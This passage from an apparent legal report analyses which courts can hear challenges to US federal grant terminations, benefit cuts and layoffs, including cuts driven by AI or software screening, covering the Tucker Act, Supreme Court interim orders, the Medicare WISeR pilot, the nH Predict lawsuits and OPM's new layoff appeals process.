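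Barrett reasoned that guidance does not become a contract merely because it concerns grants. She added that setting it aside would not reinstate any grant, since "vacating the guidance does not necessarily void decisions made under it". Roberts replied that a court that could set aside the directives could also set aside the resulting cancellations. He cited *Bowen* to argue that a judge need not split such a case in two.

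Roberts's argument is stronger than Barrett's when an agency applies a directive mechanically. If software cancels every grant that matches a rule and nobody considers the grants individually, the rule is the only basis for the cancellations. Barrett's distinction makes more sense if officials used the guidance as one consideration among several, because they might have cancelled some of the grants without it.

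Neither order was a final decision on the law. The Court has said that its interim orders "inform" how lower courts should handle similar cases, and in *APHA* Justice Neil Gorsuch rebuked judges who, in his view, had ignored *California*. Law firm Jenner & Block's *Grant Terminations and Court of Federal Claims Litigation* describes Barrett's opinion as effectively controlling. The Congressional Research Service's *Litigation Over the Trump Administration's Grant Terminations* (2026) reports that the trial judge in *California* followed that opinion in November 2025. He dismissed the claims for reinstatement but kept the challenge to the department's guidance.

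### Why a grant holder may have to choose

A plaintiff might reasonably ask a district court to strike down the guidance and, at the same time, ask the claims court for money. A statute, 28 U.S.C. 1500, can prevent this by barring the claims court from hearing a claim while the plaintiff has another suit pending elsewhere "for or in respect to" the same claim.

The Supreme Court read those words broadly in *United States v. Tohono O'odham Nation* (2011), holding that two suits concern the same claim if they rest on substantially the same facts, even when the plaintiff asks for different remedies in each. The Court acknowledged that plaintiffs might have to choose between partial remedies in different courts. Barrett cited the case in *APHA* and accepted that grant holders might have to bring their suits one after the other.

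An older claims-court precedent, *Tecon Engineers* (1965), lets a plaintiff avoid the bar and pursue both cases by filing in the claims court first. The Supreme Court criticised that line of precedent in *Tohono* without overruling it. The Sabin Center reports that recipients of cancelled solar energy grants sued in both types of court in 2025, as lawyers tried to keep both routes available.

Bringing the cases one after another takes time that a small organisation may not have. The claims court has a six-year deadline, and a case about guidance, including appeals, could use up much of that time. Damages paid to a university years later also will not bring back a research team that has already broken up.

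### How the appeals courts have ruled

A coalition of 24 attorneys general challenged the government-wide spending freeze of January 2025. In March 2026 the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, unanimously upheld the block on the freeze, according to Bloomberg Government's *Halt on White House Spending Freeze Upheld by First Circuit* (2026). The government had withdrawn the memo announcing the freeze, but Chief Judge David Barron wrote that the states were challenging the directive, "not the piece of paper that contained it". By the same logic, an agency could not end a case about a screening instruction just by deleting the prompt containing it.

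But the First Circuit also held that the trial judge could not order the government to pay the states what it had withheld. The law firm Feldesman's analysis, *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims* (2026), notes that the claims court may be unable to repair the harm either.

In *Woonasquatucket River Watershed Council v. USDA*, Barron (2026) applied the same approach in August to a freeze on energy and infrastructure grants. The trial judge had barred five agencies from freezing awards in bulk and had ordered them to resume payments. The First Circuit kept the ban but removed the order to pay. Venable's *First Circuit Allows Broad APA Relief Against Federal Funding Freeze* (2026) explains that a judge may forbid an agency to rely on an unlawful directive, even though money will probably follow, but may not enforce the payment itself.

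The distinction is narrow but real, because an agency that cannot rely on the freeze has to pay or find another lawful reason not to. An order against the freeze helps a grant holder more if the agency has paused her award than if it has cancelled it, since a cancellation is a separate decision that would stand under Barrett's reasoning. This gives an agency that expects a lawsuit a reason to cancel awards rather than pause them.

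The First Circuit has also treated Barrett's opinion as the holding of *APHA*. On that basis, it upheld a district court's power to review NIH guidance on research overheads, according to the legal site Casemine. At an October 2026 hearing about more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard, the judges seemed to doubt that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court*.

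The Fourth Circuit has been less favourable to grant holders. In *Sustainability Institute v. Trump* (2026), it held that a district court lacked jurisdiction over APA claims because the judge had ordered the government to restore access to grant funds immediately. The Ninth Circuit let a district court hear *Pacito v. Trump* (2026), a case about the refugee program, because the plaintiffs sought neither back pay nor a guarantee of future funding. The two rulings can be reconciled because jurisdiction in each case depended on whether the remedy was an order to provide money.

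That pattern does not guarantee a result for any particular grant holder. In June 2026 a district judge in the Ninth Circuit dismissed the states' claims over EPA's cancellation of solar grants in *Arizona v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), holding that the claims were contractual. The agency had taken back 93% of the funds after Congress repealed the program.

### The $20 billion climate grants

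The largest dispute concerns a program that Congress created in 2022 to finance clean energy. EPA awarded $20 billion to eight nonprofits and placed the money in Citibank accounts in their names. In March 2025 the new administration sent termination notices. Five of the nonprofits, with about $16 billion between them, sued in Washington, D.C., where Judge Tanya Chutkan blocked the terminations.

A D.C. Circuit panel reversed the district judge 2–1 in September 2025. Judge Neomi Rao, writing for the majority, thought the case was contractual because the nonprofits wanted the government to carry out its agreements. Judge Cornelia Pillard argued in dissent that the money already belonged to the nonprofits, and that they wanted the government to stop interfering with their property. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* observes that Rao's opinion described the injunction as an order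 to continue funding the grants, while Pillard's described it as an order "to get the government's hands off" the nonprofits' money.

The full D.C. Circuit agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's judgment. In *Climate United Fund v. Citibank* (2026), decided on 4 August, six of ten judges upheld the block on the termination notices. They held that EPA had probably violated the 2022 law by ending the grants only because it disagreed with the policy. The judges split five to five on the rest of the injunction, which left it in place.

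The judgment is about a page long and does not mention the Tucker Act. Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* infers that the majority must have thought the district court had jurisdiction, since it upheld an injunction based on an APA claim. That inference is sound, but it gives other grant holders no reasoning to cite. The facts are also unusual because Congress had ordered EPA to spend the money, and the money had already left the Treasury, whereas most agencies pay out grants in stages.

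The case became more complicated in July 2025, when Congress repealed the program and took back the money EPA had not yet committed. Four judges thought that EPA could probably now end the grants without violating the repealed law. One of them, Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan, would otherwise have joined the six. If the 2022 law no longer protects the grants, only the agreements do, and the dispute would then likely belong in the claims court, according to Columbia's analysis.

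On 2 November 2026, the government asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling (*Zeldin v. Climate United Fund*). It asked the justices to decide which court should hear the challenge and whether a repealed statute can support the injunction (Johansson, 2026, *EPA climate grants*). As of 3 December, the justices had neither accepted nor rejected the petition. The money remains frozen, and the government says a win could help it defeat other grant lawsuits (Phillis, 2026, *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions*, Associated Press).

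The justices could still decide only what the repeal did, leaving the question open for other grants. The D.C. Circuit seems in no hurry to write a general rule. In July 2026 it vacated a decision that had sent another group of grant holders to the claims court, but it did not say which court should hear their claims, according to Columbia Law School's *Reading the Appellate Tea Leaves of a Recent Federal Funding Order*.

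### Constitutional claims that would have no court

McMahon avoided much of this uncertainty in the humanities case by deciding only the constitutional claims and the claim that DOGE had no authority. She argued that the Tucker Act could not keep such claims out of district court, because then no court could hear them. The claims court has no jurisdiction over them because it awards money, and rights such as free speech and equal protection do not by themselves entitle anyone to payment.

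Congress could perhaps do that, but under *Webster v. Doe*, the case about the dismissed CIA technician, it would have to say so clearly. McMahon found no such statement in the Tucker Act. She also relied on *United States v. King* (1969), in which a retired Army officer sought disability pay. The Supreme Court held that the claims court could not help him because he first needed a declaration that the Army had classified his retirement wrongly.

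The government can reply that a grant holder can still sue for breach and may recover some money. But in a breach case, the court decides whether the agreement allowed the cancellation. McMahon's argument is hard to answer on this point, because an agreement might allow an agency to end a grant on a month's notice, and the agency would still violate the First Amendment by doing so to punish a viewpoint.

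It does not help a charity whose only complaint is that the software was wrong. Even the humanities grant holders did not ask for payment, and McMahon acknowledged that an order to pay specific sums might require a separate suit in the claims court.

### One AI screen and 1,000 grants

Suppose an agency has 1,000 grants of $100,000 each, all to small charities. Its leaders tell staff to run every project description through a language model and cancel any project the model rates "low value". The model flags all 1,000. Each charity has received $40,000 and was due another $60,000, so the cancellations save the agency $60 million.

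| Claim | Likely court | What a win could bring | What it would not bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screening instruction is arbitrary (APA) | District court | An order setting the instruction aside and barring further use | Reinstatement of the cancelled grants |
| Cancelling this charity's grant was arbitrary (APA) | Not district court, if Barrett's view holds | Nothing, unless the charity can recast it as a breach of contract | Reinstatement |
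| The agency broke the grant agreement | Court of Federal Claims | Damages | Reinstatement, or a ban on the screen |
| The screen punished a viewpoint (First Amendment) | District court, on McMahon's reasoning | An order setting the cancellations aside | A direct order to pay the $60,000 |
| Congress required the agency to fund these grants | Unsettled | In the D.C. Circuit, possibly an order blocking the cancellations | Certainty, until the Supreme Court rules |

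If a charity wins only the claim about the instruction, the agency must stop using the screen. This protects other charities whose grants the agency has not yet reviewed, and those that apply next year. The 1,000 cancellations stand, and the order does not require the agency to reconsider them, though it may choose to.

The plaintiffs in *APHA* ended up in roughly this position. They settled after the Supreme Court's order, and NIH agreed to put a group of their grant applications through its normal process without the disputed guidance. The settlement helped researchers with pending applications, and it shows that challenging guidance can give plaintiffs some bargaining power.

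Even a challenge to the guidance behind the cuts can fail. Justice Barrett questioned whether NIH's guidance was a final agency action, and charities that lost their grants without an instruction that applied to all of them would have only their claims for money.

It is harder to determine how much money a charity could recover. The agency will argue that a charity without a grant no longer has to provide $60,000 worth of services, so the charity has lost very little overall. If the claims court agrees, the charity might recover only what the cancellation cost it, say $8,000 in severance pay and rent. The agency would then pay $8 million if every charity sued and won, and would still save $52 million. If the court awarded the full balance, the unlawful cuts would save nothing. Whether the claims court is an effective remedy therefore depends largely on how it measures damages, and there is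 little law on that question.

Many of the charities would not sue over $8,000. A claim that small could go to a district court under the $10,000 rule, but it would still be only a claim for money.

### Whether grant cases belong there

Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in *APHA* that the case belonged in the claims court because the plaintiffs' claim that the government had unlawfully ended their grants was a claim for breach of contract. If a lawyer could avoid the Tucker Act by asking for an injunction instead of money, the Act's limits would mean little. Barrett added that suits against the United States are "available by grace and not by right", so plaintiffs must accept the remedies Congress offers. Gregory Sisk, an academic concerned about plaintiffs choosing a favourable court, argued in 2013 that claims over Indian trust property should go to the claims court.

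The D.C. Circuit panel in the climate case also saw a practical reason not to continue grant payments during a lawsuit. The government is unlikely to get the money back once a recipient has spent it, but a grant holder who wins later can still collect damages.

Woolhandler thinks the Supreme Court has misread the statutes. She argues that Congress broadened the government's consent to be sued under the APA in 1976 partly so that district courts could hear disputes over grants, and that *Bowen* confirmed this after a long review of the legislative history. She finds it odd to read the same amendment as implicitly excluding those disputes. The APA allows review only when there is "no other adequate remedy in a court", and she doubts that a court that cannot issue injunctions can provide one.

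She also argues that grants differ from the purchasing contracts that the claims court usually handles. An agency has some reason to treat its suppliers fairly, because it will have trouble buying things if it doesn't, but it has no comparable need for the people it funds. Suppliers work for profit, so money can make up for a lost contract, but it does not replace an interrupted experiment. A group of legal scholars made a similar argument from *Bowen* in a brief published by the Brennan Center (2025).

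Woolhandler is persuasive on the history, particularly because the Court in *Bowen* reversed a ruling that split questions of legality from claims for money, much as Barrett did. Her argument is a little weaker for grants whose terms come mainly from an agreement, since Massachusetts relied on a statute that required the government to pay. The practical argument for the claims court is also weaker than it seems. An appeals court can protect public money by keeping it frozen until the case ends, as has happened with the climate grants, without deciding that the grant holders sued in the wrong court.

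A grant holder may be unable to bring a claim in either court. Woolhandler cites Federal Circuit rulings that kept certain funding disputes out of the claims court because the plaintiffs wanted money with conditions on how they could spend it. In *Lummi Tribe v. United States* (2017), tribes said the government had given them too little housing money under a statutory formula. The Federal Circuit held that the claims court could not award a larger "strings-attached disbursement". A grant holder suing for damages under a signed agreement can distinguish that case. This would be harder for someone whose funding fell because software misapplied a statutory formula.

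If the cases do go to the claims court, Woolhandler wants its judges to apply the same tests that apply under the APA, including whether the agency acted rationally. One way to do this is through the duty of good faith and fair dealing that courts read into every contract. A charity could argue that an agency breached this duty by cancelling its grant because of a chatbot's answer that nobody checked. That argument would be much weaker if the agreement let the agency end the award for any reason, so the dispute over the agency-priorities clause matters for damages as well as for injunctions.

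## Benefit and staff cuts that must first go to an agency or board

A grant holder who sues in the wrong court can often start again in another, but people who lose benefits and civil servants who lose their jobs usually have to begin with an appeal that Congress has set up inside an agency. A judge will generally dismiss a lawsuit filed too early. This requirement does little harm if the agency or board can quickly correct the kind of mistake that software makes, but it does a lot if the appeal comes too late or no court may review the result.

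### When an appeal route excludes other lawsuits

Some statutes expressly forbid any lawsuit outside the appeal they provide. Others only set up an appeal, and courts infer that Congress meant it to be the only route. This inference is called implied preclusion.

The leading case is *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994). A mining company did not want non-employee union organisers to represent its miners in safety matters. It sued in a district court before the government had penalised it. Federal mine safety law let companies contest penalties before a commission and then in an appeals court, and the Supreme Court held that the company had to use that route.

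Under *Thunder Basin*, a court first asks whether it is "fairly discernible" from the statute that Congress meant to keep such disputes out of district court. If so, the court considers three factors to decide whether the particular claim is one that Congress meant to send elsewhere:

1. whether the plaintiff would lose all meaningful judicial review without the district court;
2. whether the claim is wholly collateral to the statute's review provisions, meaning that it has little to do with the disputes the agency normally decides;
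3. whether the claim is outside the agency's expertise.

All three factors favoured the plaintiff in *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023). The Federal Trade Commission had challenged a merger by Axon, a maker of police body cameras. Axon argued that the commission's in-house judges had unconstitutional protection from dismissal, and that one agency could not be both prosecutor and judge. The Supreme Court let Axon take those arguments straight to a district court. Axon's injury was having to go through an illegitimate proceeding, which a win on appeal years later could not undo. The claim had nothing to do with the merger, and the commission has expertise in competition but not in the separation of powers.

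*Axon* will rarely help someone challenging an automated cut. The Court distinguished a challenge to an agency's power to hear a case at all from a complaint about how it used that power. A claim that the software misread someone's records is plainly the second kind. A person who argues that no agency may let software make the final decision is closer to Axon's position, but a court would probably still require her to appeal first, because reversing the cut would restore what she had lost.

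### A disability claimant's appeal

The Social Security Act expressly bars claimants from bypassing the agency. Under 42 U.S.C. § 405(g), a claimant may sue in district court within 60 days of the agency's "final decision" after a hearing. Section 405(h) forbids suits under the district courts' general jurisdiction to recover on a claim "arising under" the benefits law.

Suppose software flags a woman with a spinal injury as probably recovered, and an official relies on the flag to end her disability payments. She has 60 days to ask for reconsideration by someone who took no part in the first decision. If that fails, she has another 60 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency official who considers the evidence afresh. If she loses there, she must go to the agency's Appeals Council before she can go to a district court. The court decides whether substantial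 evidence supports the agency's findings and whether the agency applied the law correctly. It can order the agency to pay benefits, but it often sends the case back for another hearing.

A recipient whose benefits are being cut can keep her payments until an administrative law judge rules, but she must ask for this within about ten days after the notice, and she may have to repay the money if she loses.

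For one person with a wrong result, this route has an important advantage over the APA. The administrative law judge decides again whether she is disabled, so she does not have to work out what was wrong with the software. But winning her case does not help other people the software flags.

A claimant must always present a claim to the agency before suing, but a court can sometimes excuse her from finishing the agency's appeals. *Mathews v. Eldridge* drew this distinction within the "final decision" requirement. Eldridge had not finished his appeals, but the Supreme Court heard his case because his demand for a hearing before the payments stopped was "entirely collateral" to whether he was disabled, and a hearing afterward could not have met that demand.

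*Bowen v. City of New York* (1986) is the closest precedent for challenging a hidden fault in a formula. The Social Security Administration had an unpublished policy of presuming that people could do unskilled work if their mental illness was not severe enough to match its list of impairments. Its regulations required it to assess each person individually. The Supreme Court let claimants sue even if they had not finished their agency appeals, and extended the 60-day deadline to sue for those who had missed it, because they could not have known about the policy.

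*City of New York* would fit a secret cut-off score that replaced individual assessment, because the Court stressed that the policy in that case was systemwide, undisclosed and contrary to the regulations. It would be a poor fit for an occasional misreading of a file. The claimants would also have to discover the cut-off score. Most policies that staff apply by hand eventually become known, but fewer people may know about a setting in a program.

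*Shalala v. Illinois Council on Long Term Care* (2000) limits early challenges. An association of nursing homes challenged the rules for penalising homes that failed Medicare inspections. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that section 405(h), which also applies to Medicare, covers challenges to a rule as well as disputes about one payment. A home had to wait for a penalty, appeal it within the agency, and then raise its objection in court, even if the agency had no power to rule on the objection. The Court kept an exception for cases in which having to go through the agency first would mean no review at all, but ordinary delay and hardship do not qualify. People whom a faulty model has already harmed may get some help from *City of New York*, but *Illinois Council* makes it very hard to challenge the model before it has been used to refuse anyone.

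### The separate route for veterans

Someone who disagrees with a benefits decision by the Department of Veterans Affairs can submit new evidence, ask a more senior employee to review the file, or appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. After the board decides, they have 120 days to appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which hears only these cases. The Federal Circuit can then review that court's decision, mainly on questions of law.

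Under 38 U.S.C. 511, courts outside the veterans' appeals system generally may not review the Department of Veterans Affairs' decisions on benefits. The Ninth Circuit applied this strictly in *Veterans for Common Sense v. Shinseki* (2012), where two organisations sued over long delays in mental health care and disability claims. The en banc court held that a district judge could not hear most of the case, because deciding whether the delays were unreasonable would mean examining individual benefit decisions.

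In *Monk v. Shulkin* (2017), the Federal Circuit held that the veterans court can hear class actions, so a group of veterans whose ratings fell because of the same software error could try to bring their claims together. At least one of them would need a suitable case before that court, and because it doesn't hold trials, they couldn't question the people who built the software there.

### Medicare's AI-assisted prior authorisation

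Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and some disabled people, has traditionally required advance approval for only a short list of treatments. In January 2026 it began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI and other software to review requests for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. The pilot is due to run through 2031.

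The software does not officially refuse anything on its own, because the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, requires a human clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal (*WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*).

Suppose an Ohio doctor asks the company to approve a spinal injection and it refuses. The doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and can ask to discuss it with a clinician, but neither she nor her patient can appeal. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2026) classifies the refusal as only a "preliminary finding" that Medicare would probably not pay. To get a decision they can appeal, the doctor must give the injection, bill Medicare, and wait for the contractor that pays Medicare claims to deny the claim. Mondaq's *CMS Releases FAQ Discussing New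 WISeR Model* explains that this denial is the "initial payment determination" that opens the appeals process.

The appeal then goes back to the same payment contractor, then to a second, independent contractor, an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a district court. The amount in dispute must be at least about $200 to reach the judge and just under $2,000 to reach the court. Many claims for a single injection are therefore too small to reach the court.

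The larger difficulty is that a patient must get the treatment before there is a denied claim to appeal. The doctor has to warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay, and a patient who goes ahead usually accepts the risk of the bill. As a result, only patients who can afford the treatment can contest a refusal.

The Supreme Court accepted this result in *Heckler v. Ringer* (1984). Freeman Ringer wanted an operation for a lung condition, but a Medicare rule barred payment for it and he could not afford it himself. The Court held that he had to have the operation and submit a claim before he could sue. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that a man who could not pay for the surgery would never have a claim to submit. A patient in Ringer's position today could invoke the "no review at all" exception, but the government would answer that a hospital willing to risk non-payment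 could bring the same challenge. A challenge to the whole pilot faces another obstacle, because the statute under which CMS tests new payment models bars review of a model's scope and duration and of the companies CMS selects.

The missing appeal is more serious because the companies receive a share of the savings from their reviews. CMS audits their decisions and cuts their pay for inaccurate ones. According to CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, it also does not pay them for a refusal that is overturned on appeal, but this safeguard works only if somebody appeals. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* quotes GAO's finding that the pay calculation uses "requests that did not result in a paid claim". If a patient gives up after the first refusal, only an audit is likely to catch a mistake.

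In letters from the first three months, which Hanson describes, CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the limit was three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters. CMS also questioned the Washington company's "denial patterns". In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two weeks. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start.

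The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained the letters through a public-records lawsuit. The group's own account, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), also describes widespread denials and reports of patient harm in an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages. The letters establish that the companies were slow and disorganised, but not how often the AI was wrong or how many patients went without care they needed.

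The pilot was still running in early December 2026. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal it, and a House committee's attempt to cut off its funding stalled. The stopgap law that funds the government expires on 11 December, which gives Congress another chance to end the pilot.

### The lawsuits over nH Predict

Many people get Medicare coverage through private insurers, in plans called Medicare Advantage. The nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing home after a hospital stay. Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it used the tool to stop paying for care against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A similar lawsuit against Humana began in Kentucky the following month.

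The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed refusals, and that more than 90% of those appeals succeeded. As with Idaho's reconsidered budgets, the 90% figure is not an error rate for all refusals. But if both figures are roughly right, appeals corrected very few of the tool's mistakes.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim excused the plaintiffs from finishing their Medicare appeals because, on the facts alleged, the appeals would be futile and the delay could cause irreparable harm. He then dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides most state-law claims against these plans. He allowed the other two, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, to proceed because they concerned UnitedHealth's own promises. The company had told members in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage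 decisions, and a court can decide whether that was true without deciding what Medicare should have covered.

The case then moved into discovery, which would not have been available in a Medicare appeal. But the surviving claims depend on what a private insurer promised its members, and patients in traditional Medicare have no comparable contract to enforce. WISeR still raises a similar question about how much clinicians actually decide.

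### Where civil servants must take a dismissal

The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 assigned federal personnel policy to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and appeals to a separate body, the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). An appeal goes first to an administrative judge and then to the board's three members, whom the president appoints. An employee who loses there can usually appeal to the Federal Circuit.

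In *Elgin v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Supreme Court held that this route is exclusive for the employees and actions it covers. Michael Elgin had lost his job with the tax authority because he had not registered for the military draft. He argued that the federal law requiring only men to register was unconstitutional sex discrimination. The board had no power to strike down a statute, but the Court still required him to go there first because the Federal Circuit could consider his argument on appeal. Elgin wanted his job back, a kind of claim the board routinely decides, whereas Axon objected to being in the agency's proceeding at all.

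Like Elgin, an employee who claims that an algorithm unlawfully selected her for a job cut can raise constitutional objections to the software only at the end of the same review process.

### The 2025 layoffs

Unions, nonprofits and local governments tried to avoid the board by challenging the plan behind the layoffs. In February 2025 the president had ordered agencies to prepare "large-scale reductions in force". Judge Susan Illston blocked the plans in May, finding that the president had probably reorganised the government without the authority of Congress. FindLaw's *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* reproduces her order. By the government's count, her earlier temporary order had stopped about 40 layoffs at 17 agencies.

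On 8 July 2025 the Supreme Court suspended the injunction. It thought the president's order and the memo implementing it were probably lawful, but expressed no view on any agency's own layoff plan. A week later, in *McMahon v. New York*, it let layoffs at the Department of Education go ahead without giving reasons. The government had argued that such claims belonged before the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the plaintiffs were challenging the dismantling of a department, not individual dismissals.

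Neither order adopted the channeling argument, so challenges to a particular agency's plan remain possible. But the layoffs continued in the meantime. Bednar (2025), in *Reductions in Force Challenges in the Federal Courts*, counted 22 district court decisions on layoffs by mid-July 2025. Judges blocked the layoffs in 14 of them. In the other eight, they refused because of threshold problems such as standing or jurisdiction, not because they found the layoffs lawful. This is good evidence that judges were deciding cases on threshold rules, although most of the rulings were preliminary.

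Unions sued again that September over plans for layoffs during a government shutdown (Roll Call, *Unions file lawsuit seeking to halt Trump shutdown layoff plans*, 2025), and Illston blocked those too. Congress then barred layoffs for a few months. The ban was due to end on 13 February 2026 (McKenzie, *OPM Seeks to Speed up Layoffs, Take Control of Appeals Processes*, 2026).

### When the board does not work as Congress intended

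Channeling works only if the board can hear the case. In early 2025 the president dismissed one MSPB member and another retired, leaving the board without the two members it needs to issue decisions. Administrative judges kept working, and an employee who lost before one of them could let the ruling become final and appeal to the Federal Circuit. Employees who won were in a worse position, because the agency could ask for review by a board that could not act.

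The Fourth Circuit considered in June 2025 whether employees still had to use this system. An association of immigration judges was challenging a policy requiring the judges to get approval before giving speeches about their work. The court agreed that such claims normally go to the board. But Congress had designed the system around an independent board, and the president had removed the Special Counsel, who investigates employees' complaints, and members of the board. The court therefore sent the case back for the trial judge to find out whether the system still worked as Congress intended.

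The Supreme Court reversed this in *Margolin v. National Association of Immigration Judges* on 26 May 2026. The Court faulted the Fourth Circuit only for deciding a question that neither side had raised (*Order List*, 2026). Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, would have gone further, writing that "Statutes change only when Congress changes them", so a malfunctioning board does not bring claims back to district court.

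In *Bonus 230*, Vladeck considers this concurrence far more consequential than the ruling. It has only two votes, but lower courts will notice Barrett's because she cast the deciding vote on a similar question about grants. Thomas is right that courts cannot rewrite a statute because circumstances have changed, but his argument is less convincing where a person cannot get a decision from anyone, because the first *Thunder Basin* factor is whether meaningful review exists. The question is less urgent now that the board again has enough members to decide cases.

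The government has dismissed some employees under the president's constitutional powers in Article II instead of the civil service law. If that law does not govern a dismissal, it is harder to argue that the employee must use its appeals. In June 2026 the full Federal Circuit agreed to hear a case about these firings (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October, District Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the firings violate the separation of powers and civil service law (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). Another judge has since let a dismissed immigration judge's challenge proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

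### OPM takes over layoff appeals

OPM has removed most layoff appeals from the board. Under a rule described in OPM's *Reduction in Force Appeals* (2026), OPM itself hears the appeal of anyone who receives a layoff notice on or after 2 September 2026.

The employee has 30 days from the date the layoff takes effect to appeal to OPM. She must prove that her agency broke a layoff rule and that she would otherwise have kept her job or had a materially better outcome. The agency must hand over its record, which includes the ranked retention register and the personnel data behind it. According to OPM's *Reduction in Force Appeals Frequently Asked Questions*, she has no right to discovery, and OPM holds a hearing only when the written record is not enough to settle an important fact or a witness's credibility. OPM can reverse the layoff and award back pay if she wins, but she "cannot obtain judicial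 review" if she loses.

OPM's case for the change is partly about speed. It aims to decide layoff appeals within 120 days, and its guidance to agencies says the board met that mark in only 55.8% of its cases in the 2025 fiscal year (OPM, 2026). The comparison is a little unfair, since the president's dismissal of a member contributed to the board's backlog. OPM also argues that it can take back the board's jurisdiction over layoffs because an OPM regulation granted it, not Congress. Bloomberg Government's *OPM Reduction-in-Force Appeals Transfer Is Lawful and Necessary* (2026), an opinion piece, likewise emphasises that Congress chose different procedures for different personnel actions.

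Raymond Limon, a former board member, replied in *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* (Government Executive, 2026) that Congress separated policy from appeals in 1978 so that an independent body would hear the appeals. He added that Congress let diplomats take layoff appeals to the board two years later, which suggests it assumed other employees could too. OPM's reading of the text is plausible, but it does not explain why the new process must exclude discovery.

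An agency cannot normally abolish judicial review by regulation, so a dismissed employee could argue that OPM's ruling is a final agency action that a district court can review under the APA. The government would probably cite *United States v. Fausto* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that an employee who had no appeal under the civil service law could not sue for back pay elsewhere. If Congress deliberately left layoffs out of the board's jurisdiction, as OPM maintains, *Fausto* might leave these employees, who could go to the Federal Circuit until September, with no court except perhaps for constitutional claims.

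Unions have challenged other OPM rules, but the suit described in FedManager's *Unions Sue to Stop OPM’s New Federal Employee Rating, Suitability Rules* does not target this one.

### Probationary employees

Probationary employees have even less protection. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that OPM had unlawfully directed that year's mass dismissals on the pretence of poor performance. He ordered agencies to correct the employees' files.

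Some of them had also argued to the MSPB that their dismissals were really layoffs and that agencies had skipped the procedures layoffs require. The board held that the dismissals were not layoffs and that it therefore had no jurisdiction. The employees appealed to the Federal Circuit (Doubleday, 2026, *Fired DHS, Interior probationary workers challenge MSPB ruling*). Meanwhile, the government told the Ninth Circuit that the district court had no jurisdiction either and that the workers are "simply out of luck" (Law360, *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*).

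If the government wins both appeals, neither the board nor a district court will have had the power to do anything about dismissals that a judge found unlawful. This is the clearest example so far of threshold rules combining to leave people without a remedy.

Under OPM's 2026 rules, future probationary appeals also go to OPM. An employee can appeal on the grounds that the agency acted for partisan political reasons or because of her marital status, or that it mishandled a dismissal based on something that happened before she was hired. A claim that software confused her with someone else is not grounds for appeal.

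### AI, faulty records and the Privacy Act

The evidence that AI chose which federal employees to dismiss is thin. OPM's layoff tool uses fixed rules, and the Pentagon's AutoRIF could reach its reported speed without AI. No public evidence shows that a named employee lost her job because of the HHS tool that screens job descriptions. In February 2025, NBC News cited unnamed sources who said an AI system would analyse employees' emailed lists of weekly accomplishments to decide whose jobs were necessary. Elon Musk denied it. Agencies selected probationary employees for dismissal mainly by their status, which a database query alone can identify.

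The use of bad data is much better documented. HHS laid off thousands of people in April 2025, and some found out when their badges stopped working. Bednar reports that the department relied on inaccurate personnel records and later reinstated hundreds of employees under pressure from the public and lawmakers.

Seven former HHS employees filed a proposed class action that June in federal court in Washington, D.C. They alleged that the department had used records it knew were unreliable, including performance ratings lower than employees had received and errors about where they worked or what they did. They sued under the Privacy Act of 1974, which requires an agency to keep records accurate enough to ensure fairness when it uses them to make a decision about someone.

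This route is useful because the act lets individuals sue in district court, and the claim does not depend on how the software works or on whether a clerk or a language model relied on the wrong rating. But the employees must show that the wrong record caused the dismissal, that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully, and that they lost money. A court can award a person who proves all this at least $1,000 in damages, but it cannot order reinstatement under the act.

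Channeling is a problem here as well. In *Kleiman v. Department of Energy* (1992), the D.C. Circuit refused to let an employee use the Privacy Act to reopen a personnel decision that he could not challenge under the civil service law. The HHS employees will have to argue that their files contained false facts, not that the department should have kept them on. That should be possible for a wrong office location, but harder for a rating that a manager might defend as opinion.

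Other employees have used the act to challenge access to their records. In October 2026 a judge ruled that OPM had unlawfully given DOGE access to personnel data, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). The ruling concerns disclosure, so it does not help someone whose data was wrong.

### Whether these bodies can examine a model

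Most of these bodies can correct one person's result. Their ability to investigate software that affected thousands of people varies a great deal.

| Body | What the person can obtain | Power to deal with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
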